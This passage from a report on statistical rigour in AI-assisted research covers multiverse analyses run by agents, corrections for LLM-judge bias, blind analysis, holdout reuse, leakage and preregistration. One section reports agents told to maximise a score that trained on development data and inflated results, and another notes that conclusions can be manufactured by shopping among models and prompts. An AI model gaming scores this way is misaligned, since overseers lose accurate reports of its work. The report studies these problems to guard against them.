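3. A separate agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. A valid option must estimate the same quantity as the paper, use statistics that suit the study's design, and not duplicate another option. This agent also chooses the significance test before anyone has seen a result.
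4. An agent writes a script that runs a grid of combinations, usually between 100 and 250.
5. A reviewing agent checks the script against the list and the data, and sends back serious errors for correction.

The rating step keeps invalid specifications from inflating the spread, as the regular-attenders specification did in the tutoring example. It rejected 281 (15%) of the 1,857 options across ten papers. The code review found five errors serious enough to stop the work and about 40 other major ones. In one case, an agent had described an invalid shuffling procedure as a randomisation test, and the procedure would have produced believable numbers.

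Gao and Xiao applied the method to ten unnamed studies from a leading management journal, at a median cost of $56 each. The table shows how many specifications gave an effect in the published direction, and how many of those effects were also significant at the 5% level.

| Paper | Published direction | Also significant | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | The effect is about half the published size |
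| B | 72% | 9% | The paper's second method gives stronger support |
| C | 95% | 3% | The paper understated its uncertainty |
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | The result holds up |
| D, second outcome | 40% | 7% | The data cover only a selected group |
| E | 22% | 0% | Most specifications point the other way |
| F, main analysis | 100% | 67% | The result holds up |
| F, secondary analysis | 68% | 20% | The evidence is weaker |
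| G | 95% | 17% | Significance is borderline |
| H | 77% | 0% | Significance depends on the choice of test |
| I | 64% | 10% | An earlier trend explains much of the effect |
| J | 93% | 47% | Nearly all the significant results fail a null test |

Effects usually kept the same direction but often lost statistical significance. In Paper C, a typical case, the treatment applied to whole areas, but the paper calculated its uncertainty from smaller units within them. If a policy covers ten towns, a thousand shops in those towns provide evidence closer to ten cases than to a thousand. When the agents calculated the uncertainty by area, the *p*-value of the paper's own specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.15. The median estimate was still about 1.2 times the published one.

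The percentage alone does not prove a paper right or wrong. It can be low because a real effect is too weak to reach significance in most specifications. It can also be high because the specifications pick up something other than the treatment. That probably happened in Paper J, where 91 specifications gave a significant effect in the published direction, but 90 of them also found an "effect" before the treatment had taken place.

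Many of the most important choices received little or no discussion in the papers. Five of the ten papers made a specific claim about robustness that their own data did not support. Since Gao and Xiao did not choose all ten papers at random, these results do not show how common such problems are.

The method's results also depend on which model runs it. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Three of the four disagreements were about which significance test to use. For Paper H, the share of specifications that supported the published result was 0% under one defensible test and 38% under another. On Paper I, GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed adjusting for the earlier trend, and 46% of its specifications supported the published result instead of 10%. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists of forks from several models.

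### Choices that fixed lists miss

Even a combined list contains only the forks that a person or model proposed. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes software that instead identifies forks from finished analyses. A language model extracts every decision from the code of each analysis and merges decisions that do the same thing. It treats two options as alternatives at one fork if a competent analyst could not do both in the same script.

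Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE to 204 of the AI analyses of red cards from Bertran and colleagues' study and to 19 analyses by human teams, and found 317 forks. Most came up in very few analyses, but 17 were both common and contested, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached each one and no option was a near-unanimous choice. Bertran and colleagues had sorted the agents' decisions into 21 categories fixed in advance, but a third of the 1,120 decisions fitted none of them. ForkSCOPE found choices that few people would think to list, such as turning off all the software's warnings.

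Readers of the written reports would also have missed many decisions. Balaji and colleagues could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human ones from the text alone. In the human study of immigration and welfare, the organisers recorded the choices of 73 teams in detail, but about 95% of the variation in the teams' estimates remained unexplained. Unrecorded choices may help to explain this variation.

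The exact number of forks means little, because repeated runs on identical input gave between 281 and 317. The common forks were much more stable, and all 40 that more than ten analyses had reached in one run of the software appeared again in an independent run. ForkSCOPE's display shows which forks affect the outcome most but hides the direction in which each option moves the result, so that users cannot easily choose options to get the answer they want.

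### How unusual is the reported result?

Once researchers have a large set of specifications, they can check where a published result falls within it. Miao and colleagues propose a measure for this, the *m*-value. A *p*-value keeps the analysis fixed and lets the data vary by chance. An *m*-value keeps the data fixed and describes how often a different acceptable analysis would produce a result at least as extreme. If *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the set, and *t*₀ is the reported result, then

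*m* = 2 × the smaller of P(*T* ≤ *t*₀) and P(*T* ≥ *t*₀).

In the tutoring example, a gain of 4.1 points is the largest of eight results, so P(*T* ≥ 4.1) is 1/8 and *m* is 0.25. A gain of 1.7 points is in the middle of the set and has an *m*-value of 1. With eight specifications, *m* cannot be lower than 0.25, so a useful *m*-value needs a much larger set.

For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues spent about $100 using agents with positive, negative and neutral views to build a set of 4,392 specifications that had passed AI review. Of these, 71% gave a negative effect. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis, so a reader who looked only at one paper's confidence interval would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

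Miao and colleagues then calculated *m*-values for 897 results that human teams had reported. If the teams had picked their analyses at random from the same set, about 5% of these values would have been below 0.05, but 13.5% were. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents.

Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. About a fifth of the human specifications used methods that did not appear in the agents' set, so some human results may look extreme only because the agents tended to choose different methods. The set also depends on the beliefs that Miao and colleagues gave the agents. When they rebuilt it with Codex, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold, which suggests that the choice of model made little difference here. A small *m*-value still shows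 only that a result is unusual, and an analyst who corrects a mistake that most others make will also get one.

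## What can a small sample checked by people establish?

The data in an analysis may themselves come from an opaque pipeline. For example, researchers who want to know how often a chatbot deceives its users might have an LLM judge label 10,000 transcripts, more than anyone will read. In a sampling audit, people check a random sample of a pipeline's outputs and use it to estimate something about all of them. The outputs can be labels, as in this example, or whole findings written by AI agents.

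Suppose people check a random 400 of the 10,000 transcripts and find the fault in 36, or 9%. The standard error is √(0.09 × 0.91 / 400), or 1.43 percentage points, so people's labels alone give 9% ± 2.8 points at 95% confidence. The margin depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the number of transcripts, so 400 checks would give almost the same margin for 10 million. But halving the margin takes four times as many checks, so researchers would like to use the judge's 10,000 labels as well.

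### Why accurate labels give wrong statistics

A judge's sensitivity is the share of faulty items that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound items that it passes. If a fraction *θ* of the items is faulty, the judge will on average flag the fraction

*p* = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity).

If a fault occurs in 1% of transcripts, and a judge is right 95% of the time both when the fault is present and when it is absent, the judge will correctly flag 0.95% of all transcripts and wrongly flag another 4.95%. The measured rate will be 5.9%, almost six times too high. Judging more transcripts would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

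The bias can also go the other way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overestimates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and underestimates the accuracy of any model above that.

Comparisons are less reliable when the judge's error rates differ between groups. Suppose two chatbots each have a fault in 5% of their transcripts, and the judge catches 90% of the faults in both. But it wrongly flags 3% of one chatbot's fault-free transcripts and 6% of the other's, perhaps because the second chatbot writes longer answers. The judge will report fault rates of about 7% and 10%. With 10,000 transcripts from each chatbot, that difference is seven standard errors, even though the chatbots are equally faulty and the judge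 is right more than 93% of the time on both.

### LLM hacking

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a scientific conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels, using several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. They ran every test with human labels and again with each set of LLM labels, and counted an LLM-based conclusion as wrong if its significance or direction differed from the human one.

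When hypotheses with and without an effect in the human labels are weighted equally, about 31% of conclusions were wrong with the best models and 50% with the smallest. GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, reported an effect in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. It missed 32% of the effects that the human labels showed and reported another 4% in the opposite direction. Random labels produced false positives in only 8% of cases, because random errors mostly hide differences between groups. The models' higher false positive rate suggests that their errors depended on the group, as in the example of the two chatbots.

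High accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure, yet half of the conclusions drawn from them were wrong. The researchers also could not predict the risk from how well people agreed with each other on a task.

Baumann and colleagues call wrong conclusions of this kind LLM hacking, whether or not they are intentional. Producing them deliberately would be easy, because for 94% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%.

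These models are now old, and current ones should make fewer labelling errors. The measure is also strict, since a result close to the 5% threshold can cross it when a few labels change. Error rates were highest near the threshold, but they were still substantial for strong effects.

The researchers compared 21 remedies. Careful prompting made little difference, and choosing the model that did best on a human-labelled sample lowered the risk by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. Replacing some of the LLM's labels with human ones, without a statistical correction, left a false-positive rate of 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels alone lowered it to about 10%. A statistical correction that combined 100 human labels with the LLM's brought it to the intended 5%, but such corrections raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with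 replacing labels without correction. With 1,000 human labels and no LLM, about 20% of conclusions were wrong, fewer on average than with any remedy that used an LLM.

### Prediction-powered inference

Corrections that combine the two kinds of label start from an identity. Write 1 for a faulty transcript and 0 for a sound one. Then, over all 10,000 transcripts,

average human label = average machine label + average of (human label − machine label).

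The judge has labelled everything, so the first term on the right is known. The second needs human labels for every transcript, but a random sample can estimate it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method, often shortened to PPI, which also covers medians and regressions. For an average, it is the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used. With *N* machine labels and *n* human checks, its standard error is

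√(*s*<sub>d</sub>²/*n* + *s*<sub>f</sub>²/*N*),

where *s*<sub>d</sub>² is the variance of the differences between human and machine labels in the checked sample, and *s*<sub>f</sub>² is the variance of the machine labels. The second part is small when *N* is large. Strictly, the formula treats the checked transcripts as separate from the *N* others, but with 400 out of 10,000 this hardly matters.

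Suppose Judge A flags 10% of all transcripts. In the 400 that people checked, it raised 8 false alarms and missed 4 faults. Each miss counts as +1 and each false alarm as −1, so the average difference is (4 − 8)/400, or −1 percentage point, and the corrected estimate is 10% − 1% = 9%. The variance of the differences is 12/400 − 0.01² = 0.0299. The standard error is √(0.0299/400 + 0.09/10,000), or 0.92 points, and the result is 9% ± 1.8 points. Without the judge, people would have needed to check almost 1,000 transcripts to get the same margin.

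Judge B flags 13% overall, with 24 false alarms and 8 misses in the sample. The average difference is −4 points, so the estimate is again 9%. But the variance of the differences is 0.0784, nearly as large as the 0.0819 of the human labels, and the margin is ±2.8 points. Although Judge B is right on 92% of transcripts, it adds nothing to the 400 human checks. It made 32 errors in a sample with 36 faults, so estimating its errors is about as hard as estimating the fault rate directly.

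The method's estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, but a bad judge widens the margin of error. The method assumes that the checked sample was drawn at random from the same source as the rest, that nobody used the sample's human labels to build or adjust the judge, and that those labels are correct. The usual formula for the margin also needs a reasonably large sample.

Auditors can use the same calculation to plan how many transcripts to check. For a margin of ±1 point, people would have to check about 3,150 transcripts if they worked alone, or about 1,760 if they also used Judge A. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for such calculations.

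### Correcting for known error rates

Epidemiologists met the same problem with medical screening tests. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, pointed out that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Their correction solves the equation for *p* above to find *θ*:

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

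Judge A flagged 32 of the 36 faulty transcripts in the sample and passed 356 of the 364 sound ones, so its sensitivity is 0.889 and its specificity 0.978. The formula gives (0.10 + 0.978 − 1)/0.867, which is again 9%.

The denominator is Youden's *J*, a common measure of a test's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by *J* magnifies any error in the numerator, slightly when *J* is 0.87 but fivefold when *J* is 0.2. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI is more precise than this correction unless the judge is perfect.

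PPI itself can be improved by giving the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply the judge's contribution by a number *λ*:

estimate = average human label in the sample + *λ* × (average machine label overall − average machine label in the sample).

Setting *λ* to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the two kinds of label vary together. For Judge A it is about 0.76 and for Judge B about 0.5. Weighting makes even Judge B useful:

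| Method | With Judge A | With Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 10% ± 0.6 | 13% ± 0.7 |
| People's 400 labels only | 9% ± 2.8 | 9% ± 2.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 9% ± 2.0 | 9% ± 3.8 |
| PPI | 9% ± 1.8 | 9% ± 2.8 |
| PPI++ | 9% ± 1.6 | 9% ± 2.3 |

The uncorrected labels have the narrowest margins because those margins leave out the judge's errors.

Chen and colleagues found the same order on real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They used 10% of the votes, 40 to 50 per comparison, to correct the labels of two LLM judges. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the 90% intervals for one chatbot's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which is hardly better than no estimate. For some combinations of judge and chatbots, the interval from uncorrected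 labels never contained the true win rate.

### Is the judge worth using?

*PPI++* describes weighting as "essentially never worse" than using human labels alone, which holds for large samples. But people most want a judge's help when they have few labels, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the weight then becomes a source of error, because the same few labels are also used to estimate how good the judge is. For data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ improves on *n* human labels only if the correlation between human and machine labels is above 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.05 for 400. Using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the margin of error also tends to make the margin too narrow. One solution is to split the labels in two and use each half to choose the weight for the other.

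Estimating a weight adds error, which may help explain why some corrections did worse than human labels alone in the tests by Baumann and colleagues.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited labels from a machine judge. If the judge is equally accurate on positive and negative items, its accuracy must exceed about 85% for the correction to help. At 90% accuracy, the correction helps only if the true share of positives is between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, between 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

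Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no statistical correction of the judge's scores can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Researchers who test the most capable models are often in this position, because they have no better model to use as the judge.

### Samples that are not random

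People often check only the transcripts that a judge has flagged, since most of the faults should be there. This reveals the judge's false alarms but none of its misses. Picking transcripts that look interesting or are quick to read causes similar problems, because the judge's errors on them may not be typical.

Uneven sampling is fine if every transcript has a known chance of selection above zero and the analysis weights each sampled transcript by the inverse of that chance. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 transcripts. People check all 100, plus a random 300 of the other 9,900. Each of those 300 represents 33 transcripts, including itself. If people find 30 faults among the flagged transcripts and one among the 300, the estimate is 30 + 33 = 63 faults, more than half of which the judge missed.

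A random sample also stops being a reliable measure of the judge's errors if researchers use it to improve the judge. If they rewrite the judge's prompt until it agrees with the 400 human labels, the judge will probably do better on those 400 than on the other 9,600, which would make the correction too small. They need separate samples for improving the judge and for measuring its errors.

### Rare faults

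If one transcript in 1,000 is faulty, a random sample of 400 will contain no faulty ones about two times in three. The usual formula would then give a rate of 0% ± 0, which understates the uncertainty. The bound used earlier for planted signals gives a rate of up to about 0.75%, or 7,500 faulty conversations a day for a chatbot that has a million.

When faults are rare, a judge often makes the estimate less precise, because its false alarms can outnumber the faults. If 1% of transcripts are faulty and a judge is right on 97% of them, 400 human labels alone give a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, and adding the judge through ordinary PPI widens it to about 1.7. PPI++ would give the judge less weight, but it would have to set that weight using labels that include only about four faulty transcripts.

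Checking more of the flagged transcripts helps to find faults, but it doesn't show how many the judge missed. In the example with 100 flagged transcripts, suppose people had found 30 faults among the flagged transcripts and none in the sample of 300 unflagged ones. The judge could still have missed up to about 98 faults in the 9,900 transcripts it passed, so the true rate could be from 0.3% to 1.3%. To narrow that range, people would have to read many more unflagged transcripts, most of which would have no faults.

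### Changes after the sample was drawn

Human labels are expensive, so researchers may want to reuse them when a new version of the chatbot appears. Suppose the new version has the fault in 30% of its transcripts, and Judge A's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge will flag 28.2%. PPI with the old sample subtracts 1 percentage point, as before, and gives 27.2%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right answer, 30%. Lee and colleagues prefer it, despite its wider margins, because it needs only the judge's error rates to stay the same, not the fault rate.

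But a judge's error rates can depend on which model it is grading. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two LLM judges marked exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, one judge's *J* was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and the other judge's was 0.18 and 0.53. Applying the same Rogan–Gladen correction to both models could then rank the wrong one higher, with high apparent confidence. In mathematics, where *J* differed less between the models, the estimates were much better. In simulations where *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

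Fiedler therefore recommends reporting *J* for every model in a comparison, with a confidence interval, before trusting a shared correction. That requires human labels for each model, so sharing a correction saves much less labeling work. If people will label a fresh random sample from each model anyway, PPI++ is usually the better way to use it. A fresh sample is also the remedy when the provider updates the judge, because an update can change the judge's error rates without anyone noticing.

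### When people are wrong

All these methods estimate what people would have said if they had labelled everything. Suppose 6 of Judge B's 24 "false alarms" were real faults that the people checking had overlooked. Then at least 42 of the 400 transcripts (10.5%) were faulty, but the correction treats all six as the judge's errors and still gives 9%. Checking more transcripts would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate too low.

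Rechecking every transcript on which people and the judge disagreed would uncover those six faults. It would not uncover any that both had missed, so somebody also has to recheck a random sample of the transcripts on which they agreed. Having several people label each transcript helps only partly, since their errors are correlated too. Mixing in transcripts with planted faults shows how often the checkers miss faults of that kind.

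Baumann and colleagues discarded texts on which the human labellers disagreed and treated the remaining labels as correct. They acknowledge that errors in those labels could have made their risk estimates too high or too low. Human judgement is a reasonable standard for deciding whether a sentence is left-wing or right-wing. But on a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, where people tend to make the same mistake, even a perfectly random sample of 10,000 human labels would give a very precise estimate only of how often people think there is a fault, which may differ from how often there is one.

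## How can a search be kept from fitting its own test?

Researchers who try many methods on one test and report the best score usually overstate how good the winning method is. Part of any score is luck, and the highest score probably includes more luck than most. AI agents make the problem worse because they can try hundreds of methods in a day.

Suppose each of 150 methods would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run. A test of 400 questions measures this with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. If the errors in the scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of the 150 scores will on average be about 2.6 standard errors above the true 80%, or about 85%.

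| Equally good methods tried | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | Expected best score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 83% |
| 150 | 2.6 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 88% |

The bias is smaller if the methods tend to make the same mistakes, because much of the chance error in their scores is then shared. If their errors have correlation *ρ*, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *ρ*). For 150 methods, a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 2.6 standard errors to 1.9.

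Testing the winner on 400 new questions removes the bias. The winner was lucky on the old questions, but its results on the new ones played no part in choosing it, so its expected score there is 80%. Rerunning it on the old questions would only give 85% again. The bias returns if researchers run all 150 methods on the new questions and pick the best.

AI agents face this problem in MLE-bench, a set of past machine-learning competitions. An agent compares its attempts on a development set, which it may use for feedback, and submits one for the final test. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which choosing the attempt with the best final-test score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had often produced a better attempt than the one they submitted. But part of that gain is selection bias, because choosing by final-test score also favours attempts that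 were lucky on that test.

### Blind analysis

Researchers can also push a result towards what they expect without noticing. Particle physicists, for example, set cuts, which are rules for deciding which recorded events to count. Several settings of a cut may be equally sensible, but each gives a slightly different count. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, give an example with 2,500 background events and no signal. Ten cuts that each keep 90% of the events should leave about 872, with a standard error of 30. If the physicists let the result influence their choice of cuts, and each cut keeps 1% more events than it should, about 963 will remain. That excess is three standard errors, enough to look like a new effect. Klein and Roodman add that a bias of 1% on every cut would take some effort or luck.

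The decision to stop checking can also bias a result. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how physicists who get an unexpected value look for a bug, probably find one, and keep fixing bugs until the value looks acceptable, then stop even if other bugs remain. Klein and Roodman looked for signs of this in past measurements of four quantities, including the neutron's lifetime. The measurements were closer to the averages published at the time than to today's values. This only suggests bias from stopping early, because experiments that used the same technique could also have shared its errors.

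In a blind analysis, physicists hide the answer until they have fixed their procedure. If they are looking for a rare event and know where it would appear in the data, they can hide that region. Physicists on experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory did this around 1990, in a search for a kaon decaying into a muon and an electron. They set their criteria for keeping or rejecting events using data outside the hidden region, then opened it and found nothing. They could therefore report an upper limit on how often the decay occurs, without any suspicion that they had adjusted the criteria to remove an unwanted event.

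If the result is a number, physicists can add a secret offset to it. The KTeV experiment did this when it measured ε′/ε, a quantity that describes a tiny difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays. Two earlier experiments had disagreed about its value, and theorists' predictions ranged from a few ten-thousandths to about 15. KTeV's software displayed only

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × fitted value + *C*.

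A random-number generator chose the sign and *C*, and the physicists knew neither. Measured in ten-thousandths, *C* was typically in the tens, large enough to hide the answer. Suppose that, in those units, the fitted value was 20, the sign was negative and *C* was −47. The screen would show −67. If a correction raised the fitted value to 23, the screen would show −70. The physicists would know that the correction mattered, but not whether it had brought the result closer to a prediction.

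The KTeV physicists could still compare their data with simulations at nearly every step. They had to remove the secret sign early to study the remaining sources of error, but they learned the result only a week before announcing it, Roodman reports in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*. The value was about 0.0028, well above the predictions. KTeV's later analyses, with more data, lowered it to about 0.0019. Blinding stops physicists from steering a result, but it does not correct faults in the detector or the method.

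Blinding also has drawbacks. It slows the work, makes some checks wait until the end, and can delay a discovery. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who had searched for a rare decay of the pion. An earlier experiment had put the decay's rate below about one in a million, so the physicist concentrated on reducing background. Then another laboratory found the decay at about one in 10,000. The signal was in the physicist's own data and "could have been seen on the first day". Physicists can reduce this risk by exploring a small part of the data openly. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes that they must then leave that part out of the final result if they want to call the analysis fully blind.

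The strictest rule forbids any change to the analysis after unblinding, but some mistakes become obvious only when people see the result. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives the hypothetical example of a dark-matter search in which every candidate appeared at midnight on the first weekend of the month, and allows changes that it would be stupid not to make. Klein and Roodman agree that nobody should publish a result they know is wrong. They advise physicists to plan for such cases and to disclose any changes they made after unblinding.

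These late corrections can bring back the bias, because people look harder for mistakes in a result they dislike. Publishing the earlier result alongside the corrected one lets readers judge how much the correction mattered. In a test of Newton's law of gravity, physicists at the University of California, Irvine published their blind measurement even though they had since improved the analysis.

### Using the same test many times

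An agent that improves a method step by step needs feedback after each attempt, so it cannot wait for a single unblinding. Each score gives the agent some information about the test data, so after enough scores its method may fit the test even if the agent has never seen the questions. This is called adaptive overfitting.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random data to show how a search can fit its own test. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random numbers as variables and a random label of +1 or −1. Half the cases were for training, and the other half were held-out data, which a researcher should use only for testing. Their simulated analyst picked 500 variables that seemed to predict the label in the training data, considering only variables that showed the same pattern in the held-out data, and combined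 them into one classifier. The classifier was right on more than 63% of the held-out cases, although no classifier can be expected to predict random labels more than 50% of the time.

Each check had revealed very little. On the held-out data, each chosen variable was shifted towards the right label by about 0.015 standard deviations, by chance. Over 500 variables, these shifts add up to about 7.6, while the random spread of the sum is √500, or about 22. The sum is therefore shifted by about a third of its spread, which gives it the right sign about 63% of the time.

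Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a reusable holdout. A program called Thresholdout stands between the analyst and the held-out data, and handles each method the analyst submits as follows:

1. It scores the method on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the scores roughly agree.
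3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. Otherwise an analyst could work out the held-out score by submitting slightly different methods until the answer changed. With enough noise, changing any single held-out case would hardly affect the probability of any answer, a property called differential privacy. The analyst therefore learns too little about individual cases to fit them. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues included 20 variables that did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

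Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true score until the budget runs out, however the analyst chooses what to submit. The analyst can make an enormous number of submissions as long as few of them use any of the budget. But for 1,000 submissions, a budget of 10, errors below 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 70 million held-out cases. The method still worked in the experiment, which used 10,000 held-out cases and settings too loose for the proof to apply.

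The guarantee also assumes that the held-out cases are drawn independently from the population of interest, and that the analyst can access them only through the program. It does not cover wrong labels, a score that measures the wrong thing, or a population that has since changed.

Agents may need less feedback than Thresholdout gives. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude Opus agents build models for eight tasks, such as recognising images. Some agents saw a score after each attempt, while others learned only whether the attempt had beaten their previous best. The second group did at least as well on held-out data. Restricting feedback also makes it easier to prove a limit on overfitting. In 50 attempts, there are only about 14 million ways to reach a seventh improvement, so only that many models could result. With 5,000 development cases,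 a margin of 4.7 percentage points covers all of these models at 95% confidence.

Even the agents that saw full scores hardly overfitted. The large development sets, with at least 5,000 cases each, probably helped. For a model that is right 90% of the time, 2.6 standard errors on 5,000 cases is only 1.1 percentage points.

Direct access to the data was much more harmful. Bertran, Roth and Wu let agents read the development data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the development score was more than 10% better than the held-out score, often because the agents had trained on the development data. They then gave fresh agents the training data and a short description of each method. The fresh agents failed to match any of the 38 inflated scores and 6 of the other 64. A hidden test, like those used with automated alignment researchers, therefore has to be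 kept where the agent cannot read it. Even that is not enough if the model saw the same data during its original training.

### Data leakage

Test data can also influence a model by accident. In data leakage, a flaw in how researchers collect, divide or prepare the data makes a model seem better at predicting than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found 22 papers that reported leakage affecting 294 studies across 17 fields. By May 2024, the list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. These counts do not show how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for papers that reported errors.

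They describe eight types of leakage in three groups:

- **The training and test data are not separate.** For example, the same case appears in both, or researchers use all the data to choose which variables to include.
- **The model uses a variable it should not have.** One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.
- **The test cases differ from those the claim is about.** One study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but its test images came from patients whose other images were in the training data.

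Research on predicting civil wars shows how much leakage can matter. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers that had published their code and data. They found errors in only four, the same four that claimed complex machine-learning models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In one of these, by Wang, the complex model scored 0.14 higher than logistic regression on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

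Wang had reused a dataset with missing values already filled in. This can leak information if the program that fills the gaps uses the test data. For instance, if it estimates a country's missing income partly from whether the country had a war, a model can then "predict" the war from the income. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the error, the lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01, and in the other three papers it disappeared.

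A reusable holdout would not have prevented these errors, because the held-out data already contained the leak. Readers could not have found the errors by reading the papers either. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about how they separated their data, chose their variables and selected their test cases. Other people can check the answers only if they have the code and data.

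### Preregistration when analyses are cheap

In a preregistration, researchers publish a dated analysis plan before they collect the data, so readers can check whether they followed it. This keeps researchers from choosing an analysis for its result only because the data do not exist yet. If an LLM can produce the data in seconds, researchers can run thousands of analyses in private, pick the one they like best and register it as their plan.

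In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether LLMs show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, with different models, prompts and other settings, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Researchers could therefore get very different results depending on which version they chose. Vaccaro wants them to preregister the exact model version, the full prompts and the rules for discarding responses, and to disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried. This commits them to one analysis and shows how much searching came before it, whereas a multiverse analysis would report the whole range of results.

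Readers need a record of every run to check that history. Most developers of AI research agents don't publish enough for this. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the logs or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop their prompts on current models, register the whole procedure, and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with no real effect to find. One was how many peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. The other was whether people who had received no treatment ate fewer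 calories on the second of two days.

The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model about 73% of the time. They also preregistered a test of their own proposal. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six did not produce one on the next model, Grok 4.20.

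In the calorie task, the figure of 73% is weak evidence of how well deliberate manipulation carries over to a new model. Thomas and colleagues counted an effect when a model picked the second day in at least 53 of 100 comparisons. Random guessing would reach that threshold about three times in ten, so if every false effect were due to luck, about 70% would vanish on the next model. Testing on a new model is still useful because it removes lucky results, as any fresh test would. But it will not remove effects caused by a prompt that misleads every model in the same way. It also leaves the texts unchanged, so researchers who chose texts that favour their hypothesis would need to collect new ones too.

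## How reliable are AI agents that run whole analyses, and can other AI systems check them?

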